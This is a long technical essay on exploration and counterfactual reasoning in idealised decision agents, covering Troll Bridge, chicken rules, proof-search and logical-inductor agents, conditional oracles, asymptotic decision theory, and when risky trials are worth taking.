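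The post first suggested that Thompson sampling might avoid this problem. This method draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. A commenter pointed out that the method is still random, and the author then agreed that a troll could punish any crossing that wasn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

The objection is that learning what causes what depends on experiments, and Troll Bridge is designed to make experiments misleading. If a drug poisoned people only during randomised trials, the trials would mislead any medical researcher, but we wouldn't conclude that randomised trials are a bad way to test drugs.

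*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) accepts this for agents that learn from rewards without reasoning about logic. Such an agent can keep crossing forever if it starts out optimistic. Demski says that a real Troll Bridge must make the agent refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, while leaving a strong sense that it could simply have crossed. If the troll punishes every crossing that isn't backed by a history of successful crossings, all reward learners fail, but refusing is the right response because no agent can build up such a history.

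By this standard, the explosions that LIEDT sees when it starts pessimistic are not evidence of a fault in its reasoning, since an optimistic start would have avoided them. The argument from Löb's theorem is more serious because, if it holds for logical inductors, no initial belief protects the agent, even though deliberate crossings were safe until it found the proof.

In a version for agents that use probabilities, crossing safely has utility 10, staying has utility 0, and the troll sets off an explosion only if the agent crosses because it had given crossing a probability of exactly zero. The agent refuses to cross even if an explosion has a utility of just -0.000001. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than about 99.99999% sure of an explosion. This agent refuses because it has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, and its probabilities respect logic, so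 it is certain of everything it has proved.

Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent that searches for proofs. They argued that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good, and such a proof would show that its logic was inconsistent, so crossing really would be a sign of disaster. Demski found this defence plausible for that agent but not for one that can take calculated risks. In chess, it makes sense to distrust a move that you usually make when you're playing badly. But if your only reason for calling a move bad is that you expect to play badly afterwards, you have no good reason to reject it just because making it would show that you're playing badly.

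Another commenter suggested letting the agent stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, while a market needs time to produce good estimates. An agent that stopped early enough to miss the proof might have to act on very poor estimates.

Eisenstat used the problem to argue for causal decision theory in a broad sense, where an agent's estimate of what an action would do can differ from its conditional expectation. If the agent can estimate that crossing is good even after proving "if I cross, I get 0", it might cross because of that estimate and not because it was exploring. The proof then fails at step 3.

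Demski objects that this gives the agent too much freedom. Demski argues, and Eisenstat came to accept, that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose estimates of what its actions would do differ from its conditional expectations. Demski therefore wants the two to agree in situations that actually arise but lets them differ in a hypothetical, such as one where the agent has proved that crossing is bad. This would block the argument from Löb's theorem, and the agent could cross without being exploited.

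The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two estimates differ. Demski considers that version unfair because it would punish every agent that doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and agents that do follow it refuse to cross anyway. As of 2021, Demski had not constructed a decision theory with these properties.

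## Can the threat of an action replace the action?

An agent that decides by searching for proofs can follow a chicken rule forever without taking a single unwanted action. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote such an agent as a short program. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its own program gave a certain output. The agent has the text of its own program, A, and of a program U that describes the world, runs A and returns a utility. It reasons in a formal theory S, such as Peano arithmetic:

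```
A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u"
        if there is no such u, stop with an error
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov devised. The agent finds out which sentences S proves by using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that lists the theorems of S until it reaches a certain sentence will stop exactly when S proves that sentence.

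### Vacuous proofs

In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if S proves that the agent doesn't take 10, S also proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", and likewise for any other utility. These proofs are vacuous because they don't depend on what taking 10 does.

Without the first loop, such proofs can trap the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the failure from Löb's theorem. Suppose S proves that the agent looks for a proof of "10 gives 0" before any other claim about 10, and for "5 gives 0.5" before any other claim about 5. The argument then runs as follows:

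1. Suppose S proves that the agent takes 5.
2. S then proves that the agent doesn't take 10, so it vacuously proves "10 gives 0".
3. The agent finds that proof first, compares 0 with 0.5 and takes 5.

If S proves that the agent takes 5, then the agent does take 5. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes 5. The agent gets half the utility it could have had, although everything S proved is true.

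### Why the rule never fires

Suppose the chicken rule checks 10 before 5. We can show that it never makes the agent take 10 if S is consistent:

1. Suppose S proves that the agent doesn't take 10.
2. The agent learns of this proof at its first check and takes 10.
3. A proof is a finite object that S can verify, and S knows the agent's program. S therefore also proves that the agent takes 10.
4. S has now proved a contradiction, so it is inconsistent.

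The argument for 5 needs a stronger assumption, because the agent checks 5 only if S doesn't prove that the agent avoids 10, and S can't prove that it has no such proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if S proved that some sentence is unprovable in S, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

It is enough for S to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If S proved that the agent doesn't take 5, the rule would make the agent take 5, and S would have proved something false. The discussion under Slepnev's post contains a weaker condition that also works for the second action: S must remain consistent when we add the axiom "S is consistent".

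The difference matters if one action is catastrophic. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". S is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, but it proves that it can prove anything, including that the agent's first check will succeed. If the agent checks 5 first, S proves that it takes 5 and so doesn't take 10. In fact, the first check fails, the second succeeds, and the agent takes 10. If 10 is fatal, the agent dies even though S is consistent. Checking 10 first would have prevented this. With Peano arithmetic itself, which almost everyone believes is sound, either order is safe.

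### How an unused rule can help

The rule affects the agent's estimates even though it is never triggered. If S proved both "10 gives 0" and "10 gives 1", it would also prove that the agent doesn't take 10. S can't prove that, so it can prove at most one utility for each action. In the original five-and-ten problem, S can prove "10 gives 1" directly from the world's program, so the agent takes 10 on the first round.

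In the altered problem, the world's program shows that taking 10 reduces utility to 0. S proves "10 gives 0", and the agent takes 5 every time. The agent can therefore tell the two problems apart before its first move.

Slepnev used the rule to solve a version of Newcomb's problem. The world's program runs A to predict the agent's choice and puts $1,000,000 in a box if the agent will take only that box. A second box always contains $1,000. S proves that taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000, so the agent takes one box without having tried either option.

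Demski has remarked that an agent like this only threatens to take the action. It is as if the agent could learn from an experiment by almost performing it. The threat works because S can verify that the agent would carry it out.

The agent can still be wrong about an action's payoff if the world reacts to the threat. Suppose 10 gives 1, unless S proves that the agent won't take 10, in which case 10 gives 0. There is no such proof, so taking 10 would give 1. But if S proved "10 gives 0", the agent would take 10 only when the chicken rule forced it to, which is exactly when 10 gives 0. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves "10 gives 0", and the agent takes 5. The troll in Troll Bridge uses a similar trick.

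### Halting-oracle agents without an explicit rule

In a comment on Garrabrant's post about the five-and-ten problem, Slepnev pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle doesn't need a separate chicken rule. The comment linked to *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which Slepnev had posted earlier as cousin_it (2017). The agent in that post collects every provable claim that an action leads to an outcome, then takes the action with the best outcome on the list.

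Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a similar agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one that can be proved in Peano arithmetic to lead to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that this agent doesn't take 5. It then vacuously proves that 5 leads to the best outcome. The agent must either take 5, which would contradict the first proof, or take another action also proved to lead to the best outcome. Peano arithmetic is sound, so the agent takes the other action, which does lead to the best outcome.

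Vacuous proofs can therefore exist, but only when they do no harm. Fallenstein gave an example in the comments on cousin_it's post. If the agent considers 10 before 5, Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes 10, and therefore also that 5 would give the better outcome, but the agent still takes 10. Demski noted in the same thread that this design contains an implicit chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can also prove that the action has excellent results, which gives it a reason to take that action.

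Benson-Tilsen proved that some version of the rule is necessary for one class of agents. These agents consider possible utilities for each action in a known order and accept the first one they can prove. They are guaranteed to make the best choice only if they start with the highest possible utility for every action. The agent that failed earlier started with a utility of 0 for the action 10.

The method works only if the program under evaluation acts on the proofs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High gives 3, Medium gives 2 and Low gives 1. Suppose we search for the output that would have been best, checking Medium before High. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Medium, so it vacuously proves that Medium gives 3, and the search picks Medium. The program outputs Low regardless of what anyone proves about it, so there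 is no threat to block the vacuous proof.

Halting oracles can't be built, and even an agent that had one could evaluate only actions whose results follow from its axioms. Suppose the result of taking 10 depends on a hidden bit b, a physical fact that the axioms don't settle. Taking 10 gives 1 if b is 1, but reduces utility to 0 forever if b is 0. The agent can observe b only by taking 10.

S can prove what 10 gives for each value of b, but not which value is correct. Slepnev's agent stops with an error. Soares and Fallenstein's agent finds no proof of what 10 gives but finds a proof that 5 gives 0.5, so it takes 5 forever, even if b is 1. It has no false belief about 10, but it loses as much utility as the agent misled by the rich trader. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested assigning a utility of 0 to any action without a provable result. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a rule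 but didn't want to call the resulting choice optimal.

### Why the probabilistic rule must fire

The proof-search agent can avoid an action forever because S never proves that the agent will avoid it. A thousand rounds without a 10 do not prove what the agent will do in the next one, but a logical inductor learns from patterns like this.

Suppose a logical-inductor agent follows the threshold rule with ε = 0.01 and stops taking 10 after round 1,000. Then "the agent takes 10 on round n" is false for every n > 1,000. Since the rule no longer makes the agent take 10, each of these sentences must have a price of at least one cent on its own round. But a logical inductor can't keep overpricing false sentences like this, because a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them.

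The price must therefore fall below one cent on some later round, and the rule then forces the agent to take 10. The same argument applies after any other round, so the agent can never permanently stop taking 10, and traders keep the frequency of forced 10s near ε. If 10 is fatal and the forced choices are independent, the agent has a 50% chance of dying within 69 rounds.

Lowering the threshold to exactly zero may not recover the harmless version, because the price of "the agent takes 10" can approach zero without ever reaching it, in which case the rule would never fire. An unused chicken rule works for the proof-search agent because it limits what S can prove, but in the market, the rich trader loses no money to a rule that never fires.

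Benson-Tilsen raises a related problem for an agent that uses a different system of logical probabilities, developed by Christiano and colleagues. A rule that the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero might only guarantee that each action has an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive real number.

### Giving proved facts full weight

Eisenstat's fix for the five-and-ten problem needs neither a threat nor a trial. It requires the market's prices to obey propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and gives every proved sentence a price of one dollar. Once the proof process has listed "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1", the event "the agent takes 10 and gets 1" must have the same price as "the agent takes 10". Therefore

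$$\mathbb{P}_n(U_n=1 \mid A_n=10)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=10 \wedge U_n=1)}{\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=10)}=1,$$

as long as the denominator isn't zero. The result is the same whether the agent gives 10 a probability of one half or one in a billion. There is no error for the division to magnify. The rich trader can't push the estimate down to 0, so the agent takes 10. If the proved sentence says that 10 gives 0, the estimate is exactly 0 and the agent never needs to try 10.

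Eisenstat thought that problems without such a proof would need new ideas. The hidden bit is an example. Propositional logic and the proved facts now imply only that

$$\mathbb{P}_n(U_n=1 \mid A_n=10)=\mathbb{P}_n(b=1 \mid A_n=10).$$

This turns a question about utility into a question about b, but the rich trader can still hold the price on the right near zero at no cost. If the agent could observe b in some other way, it could add the observation to the list of known facts, and the estimate would be correct without a trial.

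### Conditional oracles

Another approach defines what conditional probabilities mean for actions that the agent never takes. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested pretending, only in the proofs, that each agent has a small probability p of being replaced by a random program. We would then calculate the results of each action and let p shrink to zero. Slepnev objected that this solves Newcomb's problem only if the agent and the predictor's copy of it are always replaced together, which seemed too strong an assumption.

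Taylor developed a more general version in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. EDT stands for evidential decision theory. The agent asks an imaginary device, called a conditional oracle, which of two conditional probabilities is larger. For events X and Y with conditions C and D, the oracle answers that X given C is more likely than Y given D if

$$P(X \wedge C)\,P(D) > P(Y \wedge D)\,P(C).$$

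This comparison avoids division but doesn't solve the underlying problem. If the agent never takes 10 and C is "the agent takes 10", both sides are zero, so the oracle could give any answer.

Taylor therefore considers nearby cases in which every set of oracle answers has some positive probability. The agent's actions depend on those answers, so it takes 10 with some small probability δ. The probability that it takes 10 and gets 1 is also δ, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1, however small δ is. Taylor therefore requires the oracle's answers to remain correct in the limit as δ goes to zero.

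Taylor proved that an oracle meeting this requirement always exists for a finite set of programs, though it may have to choose its answers at random. An agent that uses it takes 10 in the five-and-ten problem. If taking 10 instead gives 0, the ratio is 0 for every δ, and the agent never takes 10. Taylor compares the idea to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires a strategy to remain sensible if players might make very rare mistakes. The agent accounts for such mistakes without having to make them.

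A chicken rule that applies only to actions with probability exactly zero wouldn't work in this setting. In the comments on the post, Taylor considers an agent that takes an action if and only if the action's probability is zero. As in the liar paradox, no answer is correct. If the probability is zero, the agent takes the action, so the probability should be one. If it is above zero, the agent doesn't take the action, so the probability should be zero.

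Taylor also found a failure with three actions. The oracle's answers are binary, so the agent makes this choice in two stages. In the first stage, it either stops with a utility of 0 or continues. In the second stage, it chooses between 0.5 and 1. It should obviously continue and choose 1, but it can settle on 0.5 instead. The following probabilities for a nearby case show how:

| First stage | Choice in the second stage, if reached | Probability | Utility |
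|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.5 | 0.9898 | 0.5 |
| Continue | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

When the second-stage choice is 1, the agent has nearly always stopped in the first stage. The expected utility given that choice is only 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01, compared with about 0.5 for the other choice. We can shrink the last three probabilities to zero while preserving this ranking. In the limit, the agent never stops early, but it still chooses 0.5 because of what would have happened if it had chosen 1. Taylor calls this an irrational threat and considers it a serious problem for decisions with several steps and for games in which all players get the same payoff.

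Even where the method works, the agent needs a complete program for its world that uses coin flips for anything uncertain. Suppose this program gives b a 90% chance of being 1. The estimated utility of 10 is then 0.9 for every δ, so the agent takes 10 on the first round. If b is actually 0, it loses everything from then on. If the program instead gives b a 40% chance of being 1, the agent takes 5 forever and never finds out what b is.

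## Can an agent learn from simpler copies or models of itself?

Proofs and conditional oracles work only when the agent's axioms, or its program for the world, determine what each action does. Often they don't, or the agent can't finish the computation in time. Several proposals therefore test actions on a smaller agent, at an earlier stage of the same market, or in a model of the world. Whether this helps depends on who is harmed if the test goes badly and how closely the test resembles the agent's own decision.

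### Smaller agents

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argued that a logical-inductor agent learns mostly from exploration outside its own lifetime. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can simulate one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ in the same five-and-ten problem. If the smaller agent explores and takes 10, the larger one learns what taking 10 yields. Each agent risks a fatal exploration, but few will suffer one, and it is hard to predict which.

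An agent can learn from simpler copies of itself because a logical inductor learns from facts about programs, and "the small agent takes 10 and gets 1" is such a fact. It becomes provable once the simulation finishes, even if nobody builds the small agent. An agent that learns this way can have many simulated tries before its first physical one. Similarly, a chess player who knows the rules can improve by working through games in their head, limited mainly by thinking time.

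Suppose a thousand agents of increasing size each face the altered five-and-ten problem once, in separate worlds, and each has a 0.05% chance of being forced to take 10, which kills it. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 999 agents is forced to take 10, which would leave the largest agent with no example to learn from. With 10,000 agents, an example is almost certain, but about five agents die.

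The post's author replied that agents learn faster by learning from other agents, but no agent explores less, because the standard rules require infinitely many explorations over time. Exempting the larger agents doesn't work either. If only the first 1,000 agents explored, the rich trader could price 10 correctly for them and bet against 10 from agent 1,001 onwards. Those later contracts would all lapse, so the trader would lose nothing. The larger agents would then hold a false belief about themselves despite having accurate data about the small ones.

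### Simulated trials and real ones

If the small agents exist only in a simulation, the only loss from a fatal trial is computing time. But the simulation must include the result of taking 10, so it needs a model of the world as well as a model of the agent. In the earlier problem with a hidden bit b, taking 10 yields 1 if b is 1 and ruins every later round if b is 0. Whoever sets up the simulation has to choose a value for b, and that choice determines whether the simulated agents that take 10 prosper or are ruined, so the runs give no evidence about the real b, however many there are.

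Simulation is more useful when the agent has an accurate program for the world but can't run it at full size. Small cases might then reveal a pattern that also holds for large ones, but the agent still has to work out which small cases resemble its own. Averaging decision theory skips this step by scoring each strategy on its average result over a training sequence, so whoever chooses the sequence decides which problems count as similar.

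In Turing reinforcement learning, a design for a learner with access to a computer, the agent can learn partly by observing the world and partly by running programs. Suppose a short program P describes the world but runs slowly, while a much longer program Q gives the same outputs quickly. The agent can learn from a few physical observations that the world behaves like P, because P is simple. In its spare time, it can run P and Q side by side until it is confident that they agree, and then use Q to make decisions. Comparing the programs is safe, but the agent can't learn from it whether the world follows P when someone takes 10.

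Real small agents could supply that evidence, but they may share a world with the large ones. In the altered problem, the first agent to take 10 reduces utility to 0 for every later agent.

Real trials by weaker agents are safe enough only if the environment is favorable. For example, we could assume that a weak algorithm rarely falls into traps, and that each stronger algorithm also rarely does after learning from the weaker ones. If the weakest has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap per step and runs for 10,000 steps, its total risk is about 1%. If each later stage adds half the risk of the one before, the total stays below about 2%. The agent can't confirm this assumption in advance by exploring, because exploring could kill it if the assumption is false.

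### Letting an early stage explore

*Predictable Exploration* suggests making decisions with a market that has run for less time. This early market still explores at rate ε, but a more powerful predictor can predict when. The predictor then responds to an exploratory action as it would to the same action taken habitually, which removes the error that misled LIEDT and LICDT in Newcomb's problem.

A market that has run for less time is also less intelligent, so the post splits the decision into two stages. The agent uses the early market to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning beliefs into actions, and a later market to supply the beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the policy might be to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the other player's estimated probability of cooperating. An opponent who foresees this policy has a reason to cooperate, but could exploit unconditional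 cooperation. The method wouldn't work with every opponent, since LIEDT and LICDT would defect against this policy too.

An early market has an advantage over a short proof search because it can learn to trust a predictor that uses a stronger logic than the agent does. Suppose a predictor fills a box if it can prove that the agent will take only that box, and its proofs may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic needs to stop reasoning early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to check that the predictor's conclusions are correct. According to the discussion under the post, a proof-searching agent probably has no such stopping point, but a logical inductor may well have one.

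None of this reduces the danger from a fatal action. The early market determines when to explore, but the agent still carries out the trial in the real world. The later market might predict the fatal round, and we could let it veto the trial, but then the trader that misprices 10 would no longer lose money.

### When the agent knows it won't explore

We can isolate another difficulty with early exploration in a small test environment. The agent receives an observation and a probability distribution that accurately describes its own behaviour, then outputs a utility estimate for each action. With probability 1 − ε, the environment carries out the action with the highest estimate. With probability ε, it explores by choosing uniformly at random from the set of actions A. The observation may reveal whether the environment will explore.

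We judge the agent by the utility it receives and by how accurate its estimate is for the action it takes. The distribution has to describe an agent that depends on that same distribution, so we look for a fixed point, which is a distribution that remains accurate when the agent uses it.

Suppose taking 5 always yields 0.5, while taking 10 yields 1 on clear days and 0 on stormy ones. Four days in five are clear, and the agent's observation includes the weather. An agent that uses the distribution but ignores the observation estimates that taking 10 yields 0.8 on average, so it takes 10 every day and, apart from exploration, averages 0.8. An agent that took 10 on clear days and 5 on stormy days would average 0.9.

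Updating the distribution on the observation is the obvious improvement, but the conditional estimates for actions not taken become undefined again if the observation also reveals that the agent won't explore. In that case, every action except the one it is about to take has probability zero.

Suppose the agent fills this gap by estimating that taking 10 on a clear day would give a utility of 0. It takes 5 and gets exactly the 0.5 it expected, so it passes the accuracy test. The test never checks its estimate for 10, so only its low utility reveals a problem.

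In this example, the agent could use the weather report and ignore the news about exploration. A market that keeps running can't separate the two so easily, because the extra computation that improves its other beliefs also lets it work out what the early market decided. By the time it has good information about the world, it may know that it won't take 10.

An agent can't replace forced exploration with its uncertainty about what it will do once it finishes thinking. That uncertainty could let it give each action some probability without being forced to try any of them, but the rich trader's contracts still lapse if the agent never takes 10. William_S's subsidy fails for the same reason.

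### Asking an early market about the distant future

Updateless decision theory gives early beliefs an even larger role, because a later agent defers to them about what to do. UDT1.01, a newer version of the theory, needs an early market that can evaluate situations the agent meets much later. An ordinary logical inductor can't do this, because the number of sentences it prices on day n is polynomial in n, while the number of situations it may need to evaluate grows exponentially. The prices also depend on each other, so computing one requires computing the rest.

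One possible solution sorts sentences by length into infinitely many levels. Each trader starts at the lowest level and carries its money upwards. Its bets at each level can depend only on prices from that level or lower ones, and only from the same day or earlier. Each price then depends on a finite number of others, so a program can compute it on request. The early market can therefore be used to answer a new question, although this may first require computing the prices at all the lower levels.

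The answers become unreliable for distant enough situations. A trader that kept moving all its money to higher levels would never get it back, so it has to leave some behind at the levels it passes. Above some level, it has less than a cent left. A more patient trader can bring a few dollars past that level and make the prices there arbitrarily inaccurate.

A trader can also push a price to an extreme with very little money if nobody bets against it, so it could make an action look vitally important and lock the agent into a bad decision. Auctions would make traders put down substantial sums before they could influence the agent, but how to build auctions into this design is an unsolved problem.

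### Plugging policies into models

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) replaces conditional estimates with models of the decision problem, called embedders. An embedder is a function that takes a policy and returns a utility between 0 and 1. A correct embedder F for the original five-and-ten problem gives F(5) = 0.5 and F(10) = 1.

The rich trader's usual strategy fails here because a bet on F(10) doesn't lapse when the agent takes 5. F(10) is the output of a program, so anyone can compute it even if the agent has never taken 10. A trader who keeps the price of F(10) near zero loses money once the result is known.

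The agent starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of policies. On round t it does the following:

1. For each embedder F, it asks the market what F would return if given the agent's own program, and compares this with the utility the market expects in reality.
2. It keeps F if the two agree closely enough:
$$\left|\mathbb{E}_t(F(\text{agent}))-\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)\right|<\delta_t,$$
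where the tolerance δ_t shrinks to zero over time.
3. For each embedder that passes this reality filter, it finds the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. It selects the embedder whose best policy scores highest, and follows that policy.

The last step makes the agent optimistic. If the agent gets less than the selected embedder predicted, that embedder becomes less likely to pass the filter next time. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) uses a similar rule for finite lists of deterministic environments, where the agent keeps its most favourable hypothesis until an observation contradicts it.

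ADT does well when a weaker predictor simulates the agent. Suppose action 2 pays $1,000, and the agent also receives $1,000,000 multiplied by the market's probability that it takes action 1. An ordinary exploring agent gets only $1,000, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. The correct embedder for ADT puts the policy "always take action 1" into both the predictor's calculation and the agent's choice, so the policy scores $1,000,000. An ADT agent that settles on this embedder takes action 1 every time, and its program has no separate exploration rule.

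### What the reality filter leaves untested

Suppose the list for the five-and-ten problem contains two embedders. Both return 0.5 for taking 5, but for taking 10 the "harmless" embedder returns 1 and the "fatal" one returns 0. As long as the agent is sure to take 5, both agree with reality and pass the filter. The agent then selects the harmless embedder because it predicts higher utility, and takes 10.

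This is the right choice in the original problem. In the altered problem, it can kill the agent on the first round.

The filter can also act as a hidden exploration rule. Suppose the market has already learned that 10 yields 0, and let p be the probability it assigns to the agent taking 10. The harmless embedder's expected result for the agent is p + 0.5(1 − p), while the utility the market expects in reality is 0.5(1 − p). The difference is

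$$\left[p+0.5(1-p)\right]-0.5(1-p)=p.$$

The harmless embedder therefore passes whenever p is below δ_t, and the agent then takes 10. This is the threshold rule with δ_t in place of ε. If the tolerance were fixed at 0.01, the agent would take 10 in about one round in a hundred, even though the market assigned probability 1 to 10 being worthless. A tolerance that shrinks quickly makes these trials rarer, but it may exclude the correct embedder before the market prices it accurately.

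*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* finds a related weakness in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Each does best if the other swerves, and both do worst if they crash. One possible embedder replaces the other driver with a driver who knows which policy the agent is considering. "Always go straight" then scores very well because the replacement driver learns to swerve.

If we plug in the agent itself, the embedder reproduces the real game exactly, so it passes the filter. Both drivers select this embedder, go straight and crash. The post argues that the filter should test an embedder on the policy the agent finally selects, because the agent relies on the embedder's prediction for that policy.

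This crash requires an embedder that gives different results for two programs that both always go straight. The original version of ADT had a continuity condition that excludes such embedders. The condition doesn't help in the five-and-ten example, where both embedders depend only on the action.

### Equally good policies and unequal results

The original theory included a theorem that an agent choosing the best-scoring policy in an embedder gets, in the long run, at least as much utility on average as any single policy on the list. The theorem is false. In one counterexample, two players score 1 if they make the same move and 0 otherwise, and the second player always uses the same probabilities as the first. "Always left" and "always right" both score 1. The original choice rule mixes equally good policies, so each player picks left or right with probability one half. They match only half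 the time and score 0.5 on average. The proof wrongly treated the mixture as equivalent to the policies in it.

A harsher counterexample involves two boxes, one plain and one shiny. The shiny box is worth $10 in itself. A predictor works out which box the agent's program will take and puts $1,000 in the other. Let q be the market's probability that the agent takes the shiny box. "Always take the plain box" then scores 1,000q, and "always take the shiny box" scores 1,000(1 − q) + 10. If either score were clearly higher, the agent would predictably copy that policy, and the predictor would put the money in the other box. The scores therefore settle at the same value:

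$$1000q=1000(1-q)+10,\qquad q=0.505.$$

Both fixed policies score $505, but the agent averages $5.05, which is the value of the shiny box on the rounds when the agent takes it. The embedder correctly identifies the other box as the one containing the money. The agent can't profit from this because the predictor responds to the agent's program, while the embedder changes only the action.

### Stricter filters

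*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* sets a weaker goal. The agent's average shortfall must tend to zero, but only relative to another agent that always follows the best-scoring policy in the correct embedder. With the original filter, the agent can miss even this goal in the game of chicken.

Suppose swerving yields 0.8, going straight while the other driver swerves yields 1, and a crash yields 0. One embedder assigns the chosen policy to both drivers. Its best policy swerves 90% of the time and scores 0.81. A second embedder leaves the other driver as a copy of the agent, and its best policy is to go straight. The agent can end up following the first embedder on 90% of rounds and the second on 10%. Whenever it follows the second, its copy does too and they crash. The agent's average utility is 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729, although each embedder predicts 0.81 for its own best policy.

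The post therefore adds a second filter, which makes two calculations with each embedder, one with an action plugged in directly and one with the agent plugged in, conditional on the agent taking that action. The filter multiplies any difference between the results by the probability that the agent follows that embedder's recommendation. The post improves the reality filter in a similar way. With both filters, the average shortfall tends to zero, provided that the correct embedder is on the list and passes, and that the market's estimates become accurate enough on average.

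Multiplying by this probability prevents meaningless estimates for nearly impossible choices from disqualifying an embedder. But it also lets an embedder that the agent almost never follows pass the filter no matter what it predicts. The filter can't reject a false prediction that 10 is harmless unless the agent has a noticeable chance of acting on it.

The stricter filters may also remove the theory's main advantage. A comment under the post points out that the market's ordinary action estimates, used as an embedder, always pass. Other embedders that pass can't offer more utility by their own estimates, and the commenter knew of no example where the improved theory beats an ordinary logical-inductor agent. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* had already suggested that a better reality filter might turn ADT into something like that ordinary agent.

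### The button that always shocks

ADT also requires a finite list of embedders. Suppose the agent can press a button, and the list contains infinitely many embedders. The first predicts a reward of 1 on every press. The second predicts an electric shock on the first press and a reward of 1 on every press after that. The third predicts two shocks before the rewards begin, and so on. In reality, every press gives a shock.

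After k shocks, the agent has ruled out every embedder that predicted fewer than k shocks before a reward. It has not ruled out the embedder that predicted exactly k, which predicts a reward on the next press. The optimistic agent selects that embedder and presses again. It keeps pressing forever, although each shock refutes the prediction that led to the press.

One remedy is to penalise complex embedders. Suppose that not pressing yields 0.5, and we deduct 0.06 from an embedder's score for every binary digit in the number of shocks it predicts. After 255 shocks, the most favourable remaining embedder still scores 0.52, so the agent presses again. After 256 shocks, the number has nine binary digits and the best remaining score falls to 0.46, so the agent stops. A larger penalty would make the agent stop earlier, but also give up on a button that was about to start giving rewards.

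*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* finds that gradually expanding a finite list of embedders requires stricter tolerances in its proof as the list grows, and that the correct embedder may then fail the filter.

If the first shock is fatal, the complexity penalty can save the agent only if it excludes the simplest embedder, in which every press yields 1, before the first press. An agent with a penalty that large would also refuse to press a button that really did yield 1 every time.

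## Can an agent try only the actions that look worth trying?

Forced exploration makes an agent try an action whether or not the trial is worthwhile. An agent could instead try an action only if it expects to gain more from what it learns than to lose by trying. *Musings on Exploration*, by a researcher writing as Diffractor, recommends this approach and uses AIXI as the model.

AIXI has no exploration rule. It compares complete plans, such as "take 5 forever" and "try 10 once, keep taking it if the reward is 1, and otherwise go back to 5". If the plan that includes a trial has the higher expected total reward, AIXI follows it.

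### When a trial is worth the risk

Suppose an agent has N rounds left and knows that 5 always pays 0.5. It has never taken 10 and considers three possibilities:

- With probability g, 10 is good and pays 1 every time.
- With probability d, 10 is a dud that pays 0 but does no lasting harm.
- With probability t, 10 is a trap that reduces utility to 0 in that round and every later one.

Taking 5 throughout yields 0.5N. Trying 10 now yields N if it is good, 0.5(N − 1) if it is a dud and 0 if it is a trap. The trial therefore has the higher expected total exactly when

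$$g > t + \frac{d}{N}.$$

Suppose g is 2%, d is 97% and t is 1%. With 1,000 rounds left, the right-hand side is about 1.1%, so the agent tries 10 and expects to gain about 4.5 units of utility. With 50 rounds left, the right-hand side is about 2.9%, so the agent stays with 5. If t rises to 3%, the trial isn't worthwhile however many rounds remain. Having more rounds left makes the risk of a dud matter less, because a dud loses the agent only one round, but it doesn't reduce the importance of a trap, which loses the agent every remaining round.

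If 10 turns out to be bad, this agent never takes it again. It estimates its total risk from 10 at 1%, however long it runs. An agent that is forced to take 10 with probability 0.0005 per decision would almost certainly do so within 10,000 decisions, even if it were sure that 10 was a trap.

With one round left, the condition becomes g > t + d, so the agent takes 10 only if it is more than 50% sure that 10 is good. What it learns has no value because there is no later round to use it in. *emergent exploration* makes the same point about AIXI, which explores because that is the best policy given its beliefs, but doesn't explore if it looks only one step ahead. Logical-inductor agents score each round separately, so they treat every round as if it were the last. Diffractor wants to give them a cumulative score like AIXI's.

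The best plan can be very hard to compute once traps are possible, so in the comments on the post Kosoy mentions Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, which needs less computation. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it, but ignores the others while it does so. In the example with t at 3%, an agent that drew a new hypothesis every round would draw "10 is good" about once in 50 rounds and take 10, although the trial has a negative expected value.

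### Would an agent delete its exploration rule?

Diffractor uses AIXI as an example to support the prediction that an agent would delete its exploration rule. By definition, AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its current beliefs, so it expects to do worse with forced exploration added. It already makes any trial that it considers worth the risk, so the rule only adds bets that it considers bad.

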